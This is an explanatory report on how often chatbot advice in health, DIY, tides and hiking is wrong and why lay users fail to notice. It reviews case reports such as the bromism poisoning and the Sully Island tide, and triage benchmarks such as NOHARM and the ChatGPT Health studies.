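# Wrong AI advice in safety-critical matters, and why users often do not notice it

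## What makes a wrong answer dangerous when the user cannot check it?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer system that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web, and then train it further to answer questions. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot is a product built on an LLM. When someone types a question, the provider's software puts standing instructions in front of it and often adds web pages that match the query, and the model generates a reply from all of this text (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, 2025). The user gets an answer in ordinary prose, on almost any subject.

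Some of those subjects are safety-critical, meaning that acting on wrong advice can cause death, injury or serious damage. Examples include medicine, electrical wiring, household chemicals, machinery and tides. Many of the people asking are lay users, people without training in the relevant field. They ask because they do not know the answer, which also makes it hard for them to notice when the answer is wrong. An undetected error is a wrong or dangerously incomplete answer that the user takes to be sound.

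### How many people ask

KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, polled 2,480 American adults in May 2026 and found that 29% used AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, reports that 34% of American adults ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of all adults had used one to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% had used one to help decide whether to go to a doctor. An answer that wrongly advises someone to stay at home also keeps them away from the doctor, who is the person most likely to catch the mistake.

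The developers' own counts are larger and less specific. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week bring health-related questions to ChatGPT. The figure in January was 230 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Microsoft's *Introducing Copilot Health* reports over 50 million consumer health questions a day across the company's products. These totals include questions about exercise plans as well as chest pain, so they give only an upper limit on the number of dangerous questions.

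There is less data outside health. Aviva's *AI meets DIY* (2026), an insurer's survey of 2,002 British adults, found that half had used AI for advice on home repairs. Most of the common jobs were harmless, like unclogging a drain, but 10% had used it while rewiring a light fitting or replacing a socket, and 8% while repairing or replacing a fuse box or circuit breaker.

In the same May poll, 56% of adults told KFF they were confident they could tell true from false health information from a chatbot. The share was 69% among people who used AI for health at least monthly, and 51% among those who used it occasionally or never. The poll measured confidence, not skill. Regular users may be more confident because they have learned what to look for, because confident people are more likely to become regular users, or because they have met plenty of errors and noticed few of them.

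### Advice, and machines under supervision

A chatbot gives advice that somebody asked for, whereas much of the older research on automation concerns machines that do the work while a person supervises. Tesla's Autopilot, for example, handles part of the driving, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when the system fails. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, recount how Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, tried the system in 2016 and admitted to missing exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. In the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot, also in 2016, the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

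A person supervising an automated system has to step in to prevent harm, whereas wrong advice causes harm only if the person acts on it. How well that decision protects them depends on whether they can tell a bad answer from a good one. The Tesla driver could at least see the road and had a driving licence. Someone asking whether two cleaning products are safe to mix may have only the answer to go on.

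### The vocabulary

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of seeking and weighing other information. For example, a driver might follow the satnav past a road sign that contradicts it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

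The same definition distinguishes two kinds of mistake. A commission error is following wrong automated advice, as when a driver follows the satnav into a flooded ford. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a driver sets out on a soft tyre because the tyre-pressure light stayed off. Chatbot users can make both. If someone asks whether a symptom needs a doctor and stays at home because the chatbot wrongly says "no", that is a commission error. An omission error would be listing their medicines and taking a dangerous combination because the reply contained no warning.

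A reply that leaves out the warning is also incomplete advice, meaning an answer that lacks something the user needed for safety. This fault in the adviser is easily confused with an omission error, which is a mistake by the user. A pharmacist reading the same incomplete reply might well notice the gap and make no error.

An experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* suggests that omission errors are at least as serious as commission errors. Participants prescribed medicines with software that raised alerts about possible mistakes. When the software worked correctly, prescribing errors fell by 58.8%. When it gave false alerts or failed to give needed ones, errors rose by 86.6%. Participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software failed to flag them than when they had no software, because they had come to treat the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing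 was wrong.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than its real failure rate warrants, and so missing failures. For example, a shopper who has never found a mistake on a supermarket receipt stops reading receipts, and one day doesn't notice being charged twice for the same item. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency sets in when other tasks compete with the automated one for attention. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that people are least likely to catch errors in a system that has been generally reliable, a condition that matters more for chatbots.

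Overreliance is relying on a system more than its accuracy justifies. For example, a traveller might use a translation app to read a lease before signing because it translated menus well. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat overreliance as a behaviour rather than a feeling, which distinguishes it from trust. A user can be suspicious of chatbots in general and still overrely on one at midnight because it is quick and the clinic is closed.

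### A simple model

Two quantities decide how many wrong answers get through. One is the adviser's error rate, the share of its answers that are wrong or dangerously incomplete. The other is the detection rate, the share of those errors that the user notices before acting. Together they give:

undetected errors = error rate × (1 − detection rate)

This is only a way of accounting for errors, but it separates how good the adviser is from how good the user is at catching the adviser's mistakes. Tests of chatbots usually measure only the first.

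Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Adviser A is wrong 5% of the time, and its user catches 80% of the errors. Adviser B is wrong only 2% of the time, but its user catches just 10% of them. Over 1,000 questions:

| | Wrong answers | Caught by the user | Undetected | Undetected share of all answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser A | 50 | 40 | 10 | 1.0% |
| Adviser B | 20 | 2 | 18 | 1.8% |

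Adviser B makes 60% fewer mistakes, but its user believes 80% more of them. A more accurate adviser can therefore leave its user with more undetected errors.

If the user of adviser B still caught 80% of errors, only 0.4% of answers would be undetected errors, and B would be safer than adviser A. The two would be equally safe if B's user caught 50% of errors. Adviser A is wrong two and a half times as often as B, so B's user can miss errors two and a half times as often (50% instead of 20%) before B loses its advantage. An adviser that is wrong less than 1% of the time leaves fewer undetected errors than adviser A even if its user catches none. The model therefore gives no reason to avoid making chatbots more accurate, but it shows that an improvement in accuracy is worth less than it looks if users respond by checking less, or if the remaining mistakes are the hardest to see.

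An undetected error is not yet a harm. The user has to act on it, and the consequences vary enormously:

expected harm = undetected errors × chance that the user acts on them × severity of the result

A wrong high-tide time is harmless to someone who stays at home, may leave a walker on a wide beach with wet shoes, and can drown someone walking under a cliff. An average error rate does not show these differences in harm. An adviser who makes few errors, but mostly in emergencies, may do more harm than one who makes more errors about trivial matters.

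The formula also treats each person's detection rate as fixed, though a nurse may catch most errors about medicines and hardly any about wiring. It leaves out the harm done when users reject correct advice, as they sometimes do. It also counts the harm from bad answers without comparing it with what would have happened if the person had not used AI. In a KFF (2026) poll from March, 19% of those who had used AI for health in the past year gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% gave the lack of a regular provider or an available appointment. For some of them, the alternative to a chatbot with a 2% error rate is a search engine or a guess.

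Both rates are also hard to measure, partly because researchers often test something slightly different from what the public uses. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put 50 patients' questions to two OpenAI models, both through the consumer chatbot and through the programming interface that most evaluations rely on. The medical content differed only modestly between the two routes, but the cues around it differed more. With GPT-5.4, sentences in which the model limited its own role, with phrases such as "I cannot", appeared in 42% of replies through the programming interface and about 25% in the chatbot. If such sentences prompt people to check, a detection rate measured through one route will not apply to the other.

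### Why users rarely find out

In most trades, people get better at spotting errors because they see the results of their mistakes. People who follow safety-critical advice often don't, sometimes because the harm comes much later. A socket with a loose connection works on the day it is fitted but may overheat years afterwards. In Aviva's survey, 70% of users reported completing the repair successfully with AI guidance. That is good evidence for a drain repair, because the householder can see whether the drain runs. It is much weaker evidence for a fuse box, because the householder can see that the lights are on but not whether the protection works. The 13% who spent between £250 and £499 putting failed attempts right includes only people who had noticed a problem.

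Other harms are rare enough that most people who follow the bad advice never experience them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that following some piece of wrong advice leads to injury one time in a hundred. Of the people who follow it ten times, about 90% will not be injured, and each of them will have ten experiences that seem to confirm the advice. The rest may have no sign that the advice is wrong until they are injured, when it is too late for checking to help.

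Often nobody connects the harm to the advice. A person who stores food wrongly on a chatbot's suggestion and falls ill two days later may blame a restaurant. When a patient sees a doctor after waiting three months because a chatbot made the symptom sound trivial, the doctor has no particular reason to ask about the chatbot. Many users do not follow up with a professional. KFF's March poll found that 58% of those who had used AI for physical-health advice later followed up with a doctor or other provider, and 42% of those who had used it for mental-health advice followed up with a professional.

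Satisfaction figures are therefore weak evidence about safety. In that poll, 92% of physical-health users were at least somewhat satisfied with the quality of the responses, and Kikuchi and colleagues found that 95% of chatbot health users called the information at least somewhat helpful. Much of the advice probably was helpful, but users who don't notice an error have no reason to be dissatisfied with it, so undetected errors also raise these figures.

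The usual remedy is to ask the user to check. OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT can still make mistakes and encourages people to verify important information and discuss medical decisions with their healthcare provider. Gradient Institute's *The Everyday Guide to Using AI Safely* advises readers not to make AI their only source when a mistake would be both hard to spot and have serious consequences. Those are the right cases to worry about, but lay users have to recognise them on their own. The wrong answer is usually as fluent as a right one, and as far as the user knows, all the earlier answers were fine.

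## What harm has been documented outside experiments?

Most undetected errors leave no trace, so the known cases are mostly those in which a hospital, a rescue team or a journalist became involved. The evidence linking the harm to a chatbot is much stronger in some cases than in others. Even in the best-known case, a poisoning, it depends on what the patient remembered.

### The man who ate sodium bromide

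*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department believing his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history, and at first he reported taking no medicines or supplements. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold.

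The first clue was a blood test. His chloride level was 126 millimoles per litre, well above the normal range of 98 to 108, but his sodium was normal and the electrical charges in his blood did not balance. With help from poison-control specialists, the doctors worked out that the instrument was counting bromide, which is chemically similar, as chloride. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, about 230 times the top of the reference range. Bromide builds up in the body and impairs nerve cells. It may have contributed to as many as 8% of psychiatric admissions in the early 20th century, when many over-the-counter remedies contained it.

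The cause became clear only as he recovered. He had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was unhealthy, noticed that all the advice was about reducing sodium, and decided to cut out the chloride instead. He had studied nutrition at college and considered this a personal experiment. After reading in ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, he bought sodium bromide online and used it as salt for three months. He spent three weeks in hospital and was stable at a check-up two weeks later.

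Nobody knows what ChatGPT told him, because the doctors never saw the conversation. They inferred from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0, and they suspect that the swap he read about was meant for something like cleaning. When they asked version 3.5 what can replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a remark that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This is decent evidence that the model could produce a dangerously incomplete answer, but much weaker evidence that it told this man to eat bromide. Later accounts dropped the distinction. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* states without qualification that the chatbot suggested the swap, and Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) criticises the New York Post for sensationalising a less dramatic journal article.

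The man could have looked up sodium bromide or asked a pharmacist, but he first needed a reason to doubt the answer, and his nutrition studies may have made him more confident in his plan. When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms of use, which tell customers not to rely on the output alone.

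Newer chatbots seem to do better on this question. In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (October 2026), Illingworth put the man's question and five common health questions to four chatbots. None made the bromide mistake. Illingworth thought the answers were good but found that they left things out in ways a reader would not notice. The test was small, and Illingworth had to reconstruct the man's question because the original conversation was missing. The case is also famous now, so avoiding this mistake is weak evidence that chatbots would avoid similar mistakes with less well-known chemicals.

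### The tide at Sully Island

On the morning of 14 October 2025, two people walked in the dark to Sully Island, off the coast of South Wales, along a rocky causeway that the sea covers at high tide. One of them had asked ChatGPT for the time of low tide and got the answer 9:30 am, according to Tangermann's *Two People Almost Drown After Asking ChatGPT When Low Tide Was*. They started back at around ten and met the incoming tide. Gordon Hadfield, who owns a restaurant on the shore, saw them wading in and shouted through a megaphone for them to turn back.

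These times suggest the answer was wrong by about two and a half hours or more. The RNLI, the charity that runs lifeboats around Britain and Ireland, says the tide covers the causeway roughly three hours before high water, which is also roughly three hours after low water. If low water had been at 9:30, the pair could have crossed until about 12:30. But the sea was already coming over at ten, so low water was probably at about seven or earlier. An earlier low water would also explain why they had no trouble on the way out. They crossed early, closer to the real low water, and the easy crossing gave them no reason to doubt the plan.

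A published tide table would have exposed the mistake. The causeway also has traffic lights that show when it is safe to walk across, according to an older RNLI notice. But tide tables are a limited safeguard. Bangor University research, cited in an RNLI Easter safety warning, found that only half the public claim to check tide times before visiting a beach, and only 24% can read a timetable well enough. People who struggle to read the tables have a good reason to want the answer in a sentence.

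Even a correct time for low water would have been incomplete advice without the three-hour rule. Bro Radio's *Sully Island visitors caught out by high tide* describes two women who had checked the tide times beforehand. High water was due at 8 pm, but the causeway was already impassable when they headed back just before 5 pm.

The evidence about ChatGPT's answer is somewhat better here than in the bromide case, because the user named a specific time soon after the event. It is still one person's account, and the conversation has not been published. The story became public when Anna Brees, a former BBC reporter, posted about it online, and the retellings disagree on details. Tangermann writes of swimmers whom Hadfield warned in time, while Upworthy's *ChatGPT told hikers to cross the river at high tide* describes hikers and a rescue. Upworthy also quotes a local estimate that people get into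 this kind of trouble there 10 to 20 times a year, so this type of accident is not new.

### A passage plan across Manhattan

In 2026, the boating magazine PassageMaker published a test by a boat owner with 61 years of experience, who asked an unnamed AI tool to plan a trip from Staten Island to Northport, Long Island. The route goes through Hell Gate, a stretch of New York's East River. The current there can reach 4 knots, half the boat's cruising speed, so the departure time matters a great deal.

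The tool's suggested departure time matched the owner's own research, and it came with an area-by-area analysis of tides and currents. The tool then offered a "real captain-level passage plan" and produced files of coordinates for the boat's navigation app. When the owner loaded them onto a chart, many of the points were on land. The first route ran up the FDR Drive, a highway on the east side of Manhattan, and then across Wards Island. The owner pointed this out, but the third attempt was no better.

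This case caused no harm, but it is the best documented of the cases. The owner quoted the replies, compared the AI routes with a manual one on the chart, and knew from dozens of trips where the boat should go. The tool gave its good advice about currents in prose that a reader could follow, but the dangerous part was in lists of latitudes and longitudes, which look much the same whether they mark a channel or a road. The tool recommended loading official charts to verify buoy positions and temporary restrictions. Anyone who did so would have seen the highway, but the wording suggests a final check for small changes to an otherwise sound route.

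### An email to a ship's captain

*Ship Captain Believes ChatGPT Told Him To Change Course* (Konrad, 2023), on the shipping news site gCaptain, reports a much weaker case. The captain of an American ship had emailed the shipowner about several minor safety concerns with the route and cargo. Normally a superintendent ashore would consult experienced captains, cargo planners and engineers before replying, but this time the answer came quickly. The opening and closing pleasantries read as though a person had written them, but the captain thought the advice in between sounded like AI. The advice would have required a change of course, and the captain did not follow it.

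Nobody proved that an AI wrote the message. The captain stayed anonymous, and the suspicion rested only on the style and perhaps the speed of the reply. Konrad, a former captain, found the advice trite and unlikely to endanger the ship. If the suspicion was right, the more serious worry is that the captain had asked for a second opinion from experienced people and received something that only looked like one. The captain could have asked the owner to say who had reviewed the concerns. Konrad suggested that shipping companies should disclose any use of AI in messages to ships.

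### Rescue teams and poison centres

Statements from rescuers became more common in 2026. At the end of August, three novice hikers got stranded on Mount Shasta in California after relying heavily on Gemini, Google's chatbot, for their route and packing list. The county sheriff's office said Gemini had advised them to bring far too little food and water, according to ABC News' *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026), which carried the office's statement. Gemini had also reportedly told them the climb would take eight hours (Moon, 2026, in *PSA*).

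They left their camp at 3 am and reached the top 16 hours later, at about 7 pm. The sheriff's office advises hikers to turn back at noon if they haven't reached the summit, and to call the local ranger station before a trip. A call might well have corrected the plan. But the hikers also had a warning during the climb, because their eight hours were up by 11 am and they were still short of the summit. They kept climbing until evening, then lost the route in the dark, and one of them injured a knee. If the reports are right, Gemini's advice was bad, but it was only one of several causes.

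Other attributions have held up less well. On 7 October 2026, *Teenager Rescued After Using Claude AI to Plot Route* (Haro, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chatbot Claude had sent a 16-year-old off course on Crown Mountain in British Columbia, where a helicopter crew had to pull him off a cliff. In Haro's follow-up two days later, *Teen Hiker Rescued in British Columbia Says AI Isn't to Blame*, the hiker said that he had spent three days planning with Google Maps and the hiking app AllTrails, had used Claude mostly to decide what to pack, and had taken a wrong turn onto an unmarked route. He may have had reasons to play down Claude's role, which can't be determined without the conversation.

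French poison centres have reported the opposite error, where AI answers frighten people who are in little danger. Noovo Info's *«Manger du moisi, c'est grave?»* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, describes calls about yoghurt one day past its date and a salad that had contained a slug. In July and August calls rose by 22% in Toulouse, 33% in Lyon, 51% in Bordeaux and 78% in Marseille, where the increase later reached 140%. Activity in Paris has at times more than doubled. Jérôme Langrand, who runs the Paris centre, says the surge there began on 23 July, when Google introduced AI summaries in its French search results.

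Langrand says that in at least half of the calls, people mention having consulted Google, ChatGPT or something similar. That share is consistent with a doubling of calls, which would make half of them extra. Some of these callers would have phoned anyway, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but the link to AI is more convincing than in most single incidents.

Advice to ring a poison centre is quite safe for the caller, since a nurse answers and corrects any false alarm, but unnecessary calls could delay help for other people. In Marseille, emergency doctors who urgently need an antidote for a patient in a coma call the same single line, and one clinician covers it at night. The centre's director warned that waiting could have serious consequences for such patients, though AFP reported no case in which it had.

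### Why incidents cannot give a rate

Incident reports cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because they give neither the total number of failures nor the number of uses. A wrong answer becomes a public incident only if the user believes it and acts on it, something goes visibly wrong, somebody connects this to the chatbot, and the story reaches a doctor, a rescuer or a journalist. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people ask a million questions about tides and 2% of the answers are dangerously wrong. If users believe half of those 20,000 answers, one in a hundred of the believers gets into trouble, and one in ten of those cases becomes public, there will be ten reports. There would also be ten reports if the error rate were 0.2%, a tenth as high, and every case of trouble became public.

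Successes rarely make the news. Hikers who follow a chatbot's plan and get home safely, for example, have no reason to call the sheriff for help. Konrad mentions that gCaptain had also received reports of ChatGPT identifying hazards that people had overlooked in planning a voyage.

Records of users' conversations with chatbots are usually missing too. After the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground in 1995, investigators could examine the equipment and question the officers, but nobody carries out a comparable inquiry when a chatbot gives someone the wrong tide time. Lawsuits may eventually make more conversations public. For now, a complaint like the one in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice* is an allegation that the court has not yet tested.

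Nobody counts how many people plan mountain walks with a chatbot, and developers' counts of total use are too broad to show it. At Grand Teton National Park in Wyoming, the share of visitors who report using AI for travel information rose from zero to 26% in about a year, according to *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry* (Peterson, 2026). Search-and-rescue calls in Wyoming did not rise with it. There had been 312 by late October 2026, compared with 466 in all of 2025 and 377 in 2024. At an even pace, 2026 would end with about 385.

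That is some evidence against a large effect, but these totals are too coarse to reveal a small one. The Forest Service office at Mount Shasta averages a dozen rescues a year and expected about that many in 2026, including the three Gemini users. Two or three extra rescues would be hard to tell from ordinary variation.

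## How often is the advice wrong?

To measure an error rate, researchers have to ask a chatbot a fixed set of questions and have someone who knows the subject grade the answers. *The risks of using ChatGPT to obtain common safety-related information and advice* (Oviedo-Trespalacios, Peden and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to assess answers about everyday hazards. In January 2023, specialists posed as curious members of the public and asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, about nine risks and how to reduce them. The topics included phone use while driving, children near water, falls among older people, and fatigue when operating heavy machinery. The specialists then compared the replies with published research.

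The specialists concluded that using ChatGPT for this kind of advice could carry significant risks, and that some of its statements were incorrect or potentially harmful. The problems with its advice on driving and drowning were milder than that conclusion suggests. ChatGPT correctly described phone use at the wheel as dangerous and recommended avoiding it. But it called phone use a leading cause of crashes, apparently based on American data that may not apply elsewhere, and it didn't mention apps that block phone use while driving. It correctly identified children under five as the group at highest risk of drowning, and most of its drowning advice matched that of paediatricians and lifesaving organisations. But it gave no guidance about floods and little detail about fencing a home pool on all four sides.

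Most of these faults are omissions. A parent could read the drowning advice, find nothing false in it, and still not know how to fence the pool. The study doesn't show how common such omissions are, because the specialists generally asked each question once and did not calculate an error rate. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date. Medical researchers have since counted errors systematically in much newer models, and many of the errors they found were also omissions.

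### What medical advice leaves out

*First, do NOHARM* (2025) introduced a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), and its latest version covers models released in 2026. The cases come from Stanford Health Care, where family doctors and other generalists can write to a specialist for advice about a patient. The researchers changed details to prevent patients from being identified, and specialists approved ten cases in each of ten fields, such as cardiology and neurology. The researchers also made ten variants of each case, with changes that should not affect the advice, to test whether the models' answers stayed the same.

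To list what a good or bad answer might contain, the researchers then had eight LLMs propose suitable and unsuitable actions for each case, and merged the duplicates to leave 4,249 actions. For a simple urinary infection, for example, the list might include a urine test and a standard antibiotic, but also opioid painkillers. Three doctors from a panel of 29 separately rated each action from 1 to 9. A 9 meant that leaving the action out could cause severe harm, and a 1 meant that carrying it out could. An error counted as severe only if all three doctors had rated it that way.

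An automatic grader, built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared each answer with the list. The grader agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with one another, scoring 0.80 against their 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The researchers tested 20 LLMs and four specialised clinical tools. The share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% for the safest system to 24.6% for the least safe. More than 80% of the severe errors were "errors of omission", meaning the advice was incomplete. The clinical tools, which search medical literature before answering, did better than the general-purpose models, the kind most lay users have.

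In one example, a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction after an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. Her next dose was due in two weeks, and she wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised against giving it and recommended contacting her cancer specialist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro called a cautious second attempt reasonable, and set out which medicines to give first, how slowly to run the infusion and how often to check her vital signs. The researchers present Gemini's answer as the weaker one, but a lay user would have trouble seeing why, because it includes many precautions and a warning that the next reaction could be worse.

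The percentages are not rates of injury. The grader was strict, and often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor reading the answer might add automatically. The researchers treated the answers as complete plans that somebody would follow exactly. A doctor is unlikely to do that, but a lay user might, so the strictness is less of a flaw when judging advice to the public than advice to doctors. However, the public asks different questions, and most people don't supply a tidy medical history.

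*No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a paper on the automatic grading of medical answers, cites a physician-led evaluation that found 5% to 13% of chatbot replies to real patients' questions unsafe. It also cites a researcher who had several LLMs score the same material and found almost no agreement on the absolute scores (0.042 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement). A harm rate from an automatic grader therefore means little until somebody has compared the grader with doctors, as the NOHARM researchers did.

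Their benchmark also assessed giving no advice at all, which had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any LLM they tested. Someone who can't reach a specialist may be better off with a flawed answer than with none, at least for problems like these, where a doctor had already decided that the patient needed expert advice. In a population of mostly healthy people, doing nothing would look much safer.

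Doctors leave things out too. In April 2026 the researchers gave 101 American generalists six cases each: two with ordinary reference materials, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. GPT-5.4 improved their plans, but the assisted doctors still scored below the leading LLMs working alone. They often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. Adding all of its suggestions to the doctors' own plans would have produced higher scores than either the doctors or GPT-5.4 achieved, because the two tended to miss different things.

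### ChatGPT Health and the 52% figure

Most of the patients in NOHARM were in no immediate danger, and the questions came from doctors. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) examined advice on how urgently to seek care, which people decide at home. The team tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They ran the test on 9–11 January, when according to its log the product used a version of GPT-5 mini.

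Doctors wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, while the other added measurements such as blood tests. The researchers ran each of the resulting 60 short case descriptions, or vignettes, under 16 conditions, covering every combination of the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's gender, whether family or friends had played down the symptoms, and whether something made it hard to get care. This produced 960 responses, but they cover only 30 scenarios because the 16 conditions varied the patient's circumstances and added no new illnesses.

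ChatGPT Health had to choose among four levels of urgency: monitor at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. It under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning it advised less urgent care than the patient needed.

According to the study's supplement, that figure represents 33 of 64 responses, all about two illnesses. One is a worsening asthma attack, which ChatGPT Health under-triaged 28 times out of 32. The other is diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin, which it under-triaged 5 times out of 32. In a separate set of more obvious emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the main artery from the heart), it chose the emergency department all 128 times. Combining the two sets would give 33 out of 192, or 17%. Both figures depend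 on which illnesses the researchers chose, so neither is a rate for emergencies in general.

The explanations in the under-triaged answers are more worrying than the percentage, because they would have looked sensible to a patient. In one, ChatGPT Health correctly identified the pattern as probable early or mild ketoacidosis, yet recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. In the asthma answers, it repeatedly treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. One version of that case included a raised carbon dioxide level which, together with the other measurements, pointed to approaching respiratory failure.

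Most of the errors were over-triage, meaning that ChatGPT Health recommended more care than the patient needed. Across all the cases with a single correct answer, it over-triaged 25% and under-triaged 9%. When monitoring at home was the right answer, it chose this only 35% of the time, and under 5% of the time when it was given symptoms but no measurements. Like the false alarms that reached French poison centres, over-triage takes up time and causes worry, but for the individual it is much less dangerous than staying at home with ketoacidosis.

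Some results depended on details that should not have mattered. In borderline cases, the recommended urgency shifted in 13% of responses when family or friends had played down the symptoms, and in 3% when they had not. Most shifts were toward less urgent care. In another scenario, a person described suicidal thoughts and a method. A crisis message appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt contained only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also included laboratory results and vital signs.

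### How much did the answer format matter?

The prompts told ChatGPT Health to explain briefly, choose exactly one letter from A to D and state its confidence. It had to rely only on the information in the message and choose a letter even if it would normally have asked a question first. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) objected in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that people do not use chatbots like this. They ran two studies to measure how much the format had affected the result, and the studies supported different conclusions.

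For the first, the researchers used LLMs to help write 17 similar scenarios and gave them to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Accuracy was 64% in the exam format and 70% when the models received messages in a patient's style and could answer freely. The biggest difference came from an asthma case where the researchers changed only the form of the answer. When the models had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 picked the emergency department in 4 of 25 attempts, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When they could answer in prose, all three recommended emergency care all 25 times. The two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

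This result could mean that the forced letter caused the failure, but the scenarios were also new, and the one about ketoacidosis described a much sicker patient than the original. The second study therefore used the 60 original vignettes, with one version of the patient instead of 16. The researchers tested GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, and the same Claude and Gemini models. They used both the original wording and a rewrite in a patient's voice that kept all the facts, and asked for either a letter or a free answer. For free answers, two LLM judges decided which letter the main recommendation matched.

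| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable urgency, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Forced letter, with explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's voice | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's voice | Forced letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time the most natural format gave the worst scores. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers blamed the answer format rather than the models' ability, but they now say the evidence does not support this as a general claim.

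The 50% needs the same scrutiny as the original 52%. In every one of those misses, the judges classed the answer as "within 24–48 hours". But the advice in the symptom-only cases was typically to be seen the same day. For suspected ketoacidosis, it was to check glucose and ketones (acids that build up when insulin is short) immediately, and to go to the emergency department if the levels were high or checking was impossible. The four-letter scale has no option for "today, or now if this test is bad", so the judges had to choose a more urgent or less urgent option. In 60% of all the free-text answers, the urgency depended on something the patient still had to check or report. A doctor rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe.

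The reply shows that 52% is not a general failure rate for AI in emergencies. With the original prompts, the six models under-triaged in 8 of 48 emergency responses, all for the asthma case without measurements. For the version of the patient used in the reply, ChatGPT Health had under-triaged only one of the four emergency vignettes. Much of the 52% therefore comes from repeating one asthma scenario, and the reviewing doctor doubted that the emergency department was the only right answer to it.

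But Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so they have not shown that it would have done better in ordinary conversation. They also don't dispute the finding that reassurance from relatives can lower the recommended urgency. Because the model produces a new answer for each format, their design can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in the scoring. In every format, most answers to the symptom-only asthma case recommended less urgent care than the emergency department.

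A good nurse would give conditional advice over the phone, but it leaves part of the judgement to the patient. Someone with type 1 diabetes may have a meter at home. Someone who doesn't know they have diabetes wouldn't have one, and would have to notice the instruction about what to do if they couldn't check. In real use, the patient could write back and the chatbot could revise its advice, but neither team tested this. Fraile Navarro and colleagues regard a test with scripted patient replies as the most important experiment missing from this field, including from their own work.

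### When AI outperforms doctors

On some medical tasks, AI now makes far fewer errors than doctors do. In October 2026, *Science* published a study of Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI, *Building Medical Superintelligence*, 2026). On very hard cases, the system reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist doctors who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%. Doctors without reference materials scored 22% on the hard cases, according to Park's report for the Korean news site iNews24 (2026).

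*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the research, describes the test, which turns 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into step-by-step exercises. The doctor or AI system starts with a little information, asks questions, orders tests and decides when to commit to a diagnosis. A separate LLM holds the case file and reveals only what the doctor or system asks for. MAI-DxO organises several AI agents so that they debate a case as a panel of doctors might.

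MAI-DxO can run on models from several companies. According to Syzov's report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), it performed best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and much of the improvement came from these stronger models. In the earlier version, the panel arrangement raised the accuracy of off-the-shelf models by an average of 11 percentage points.

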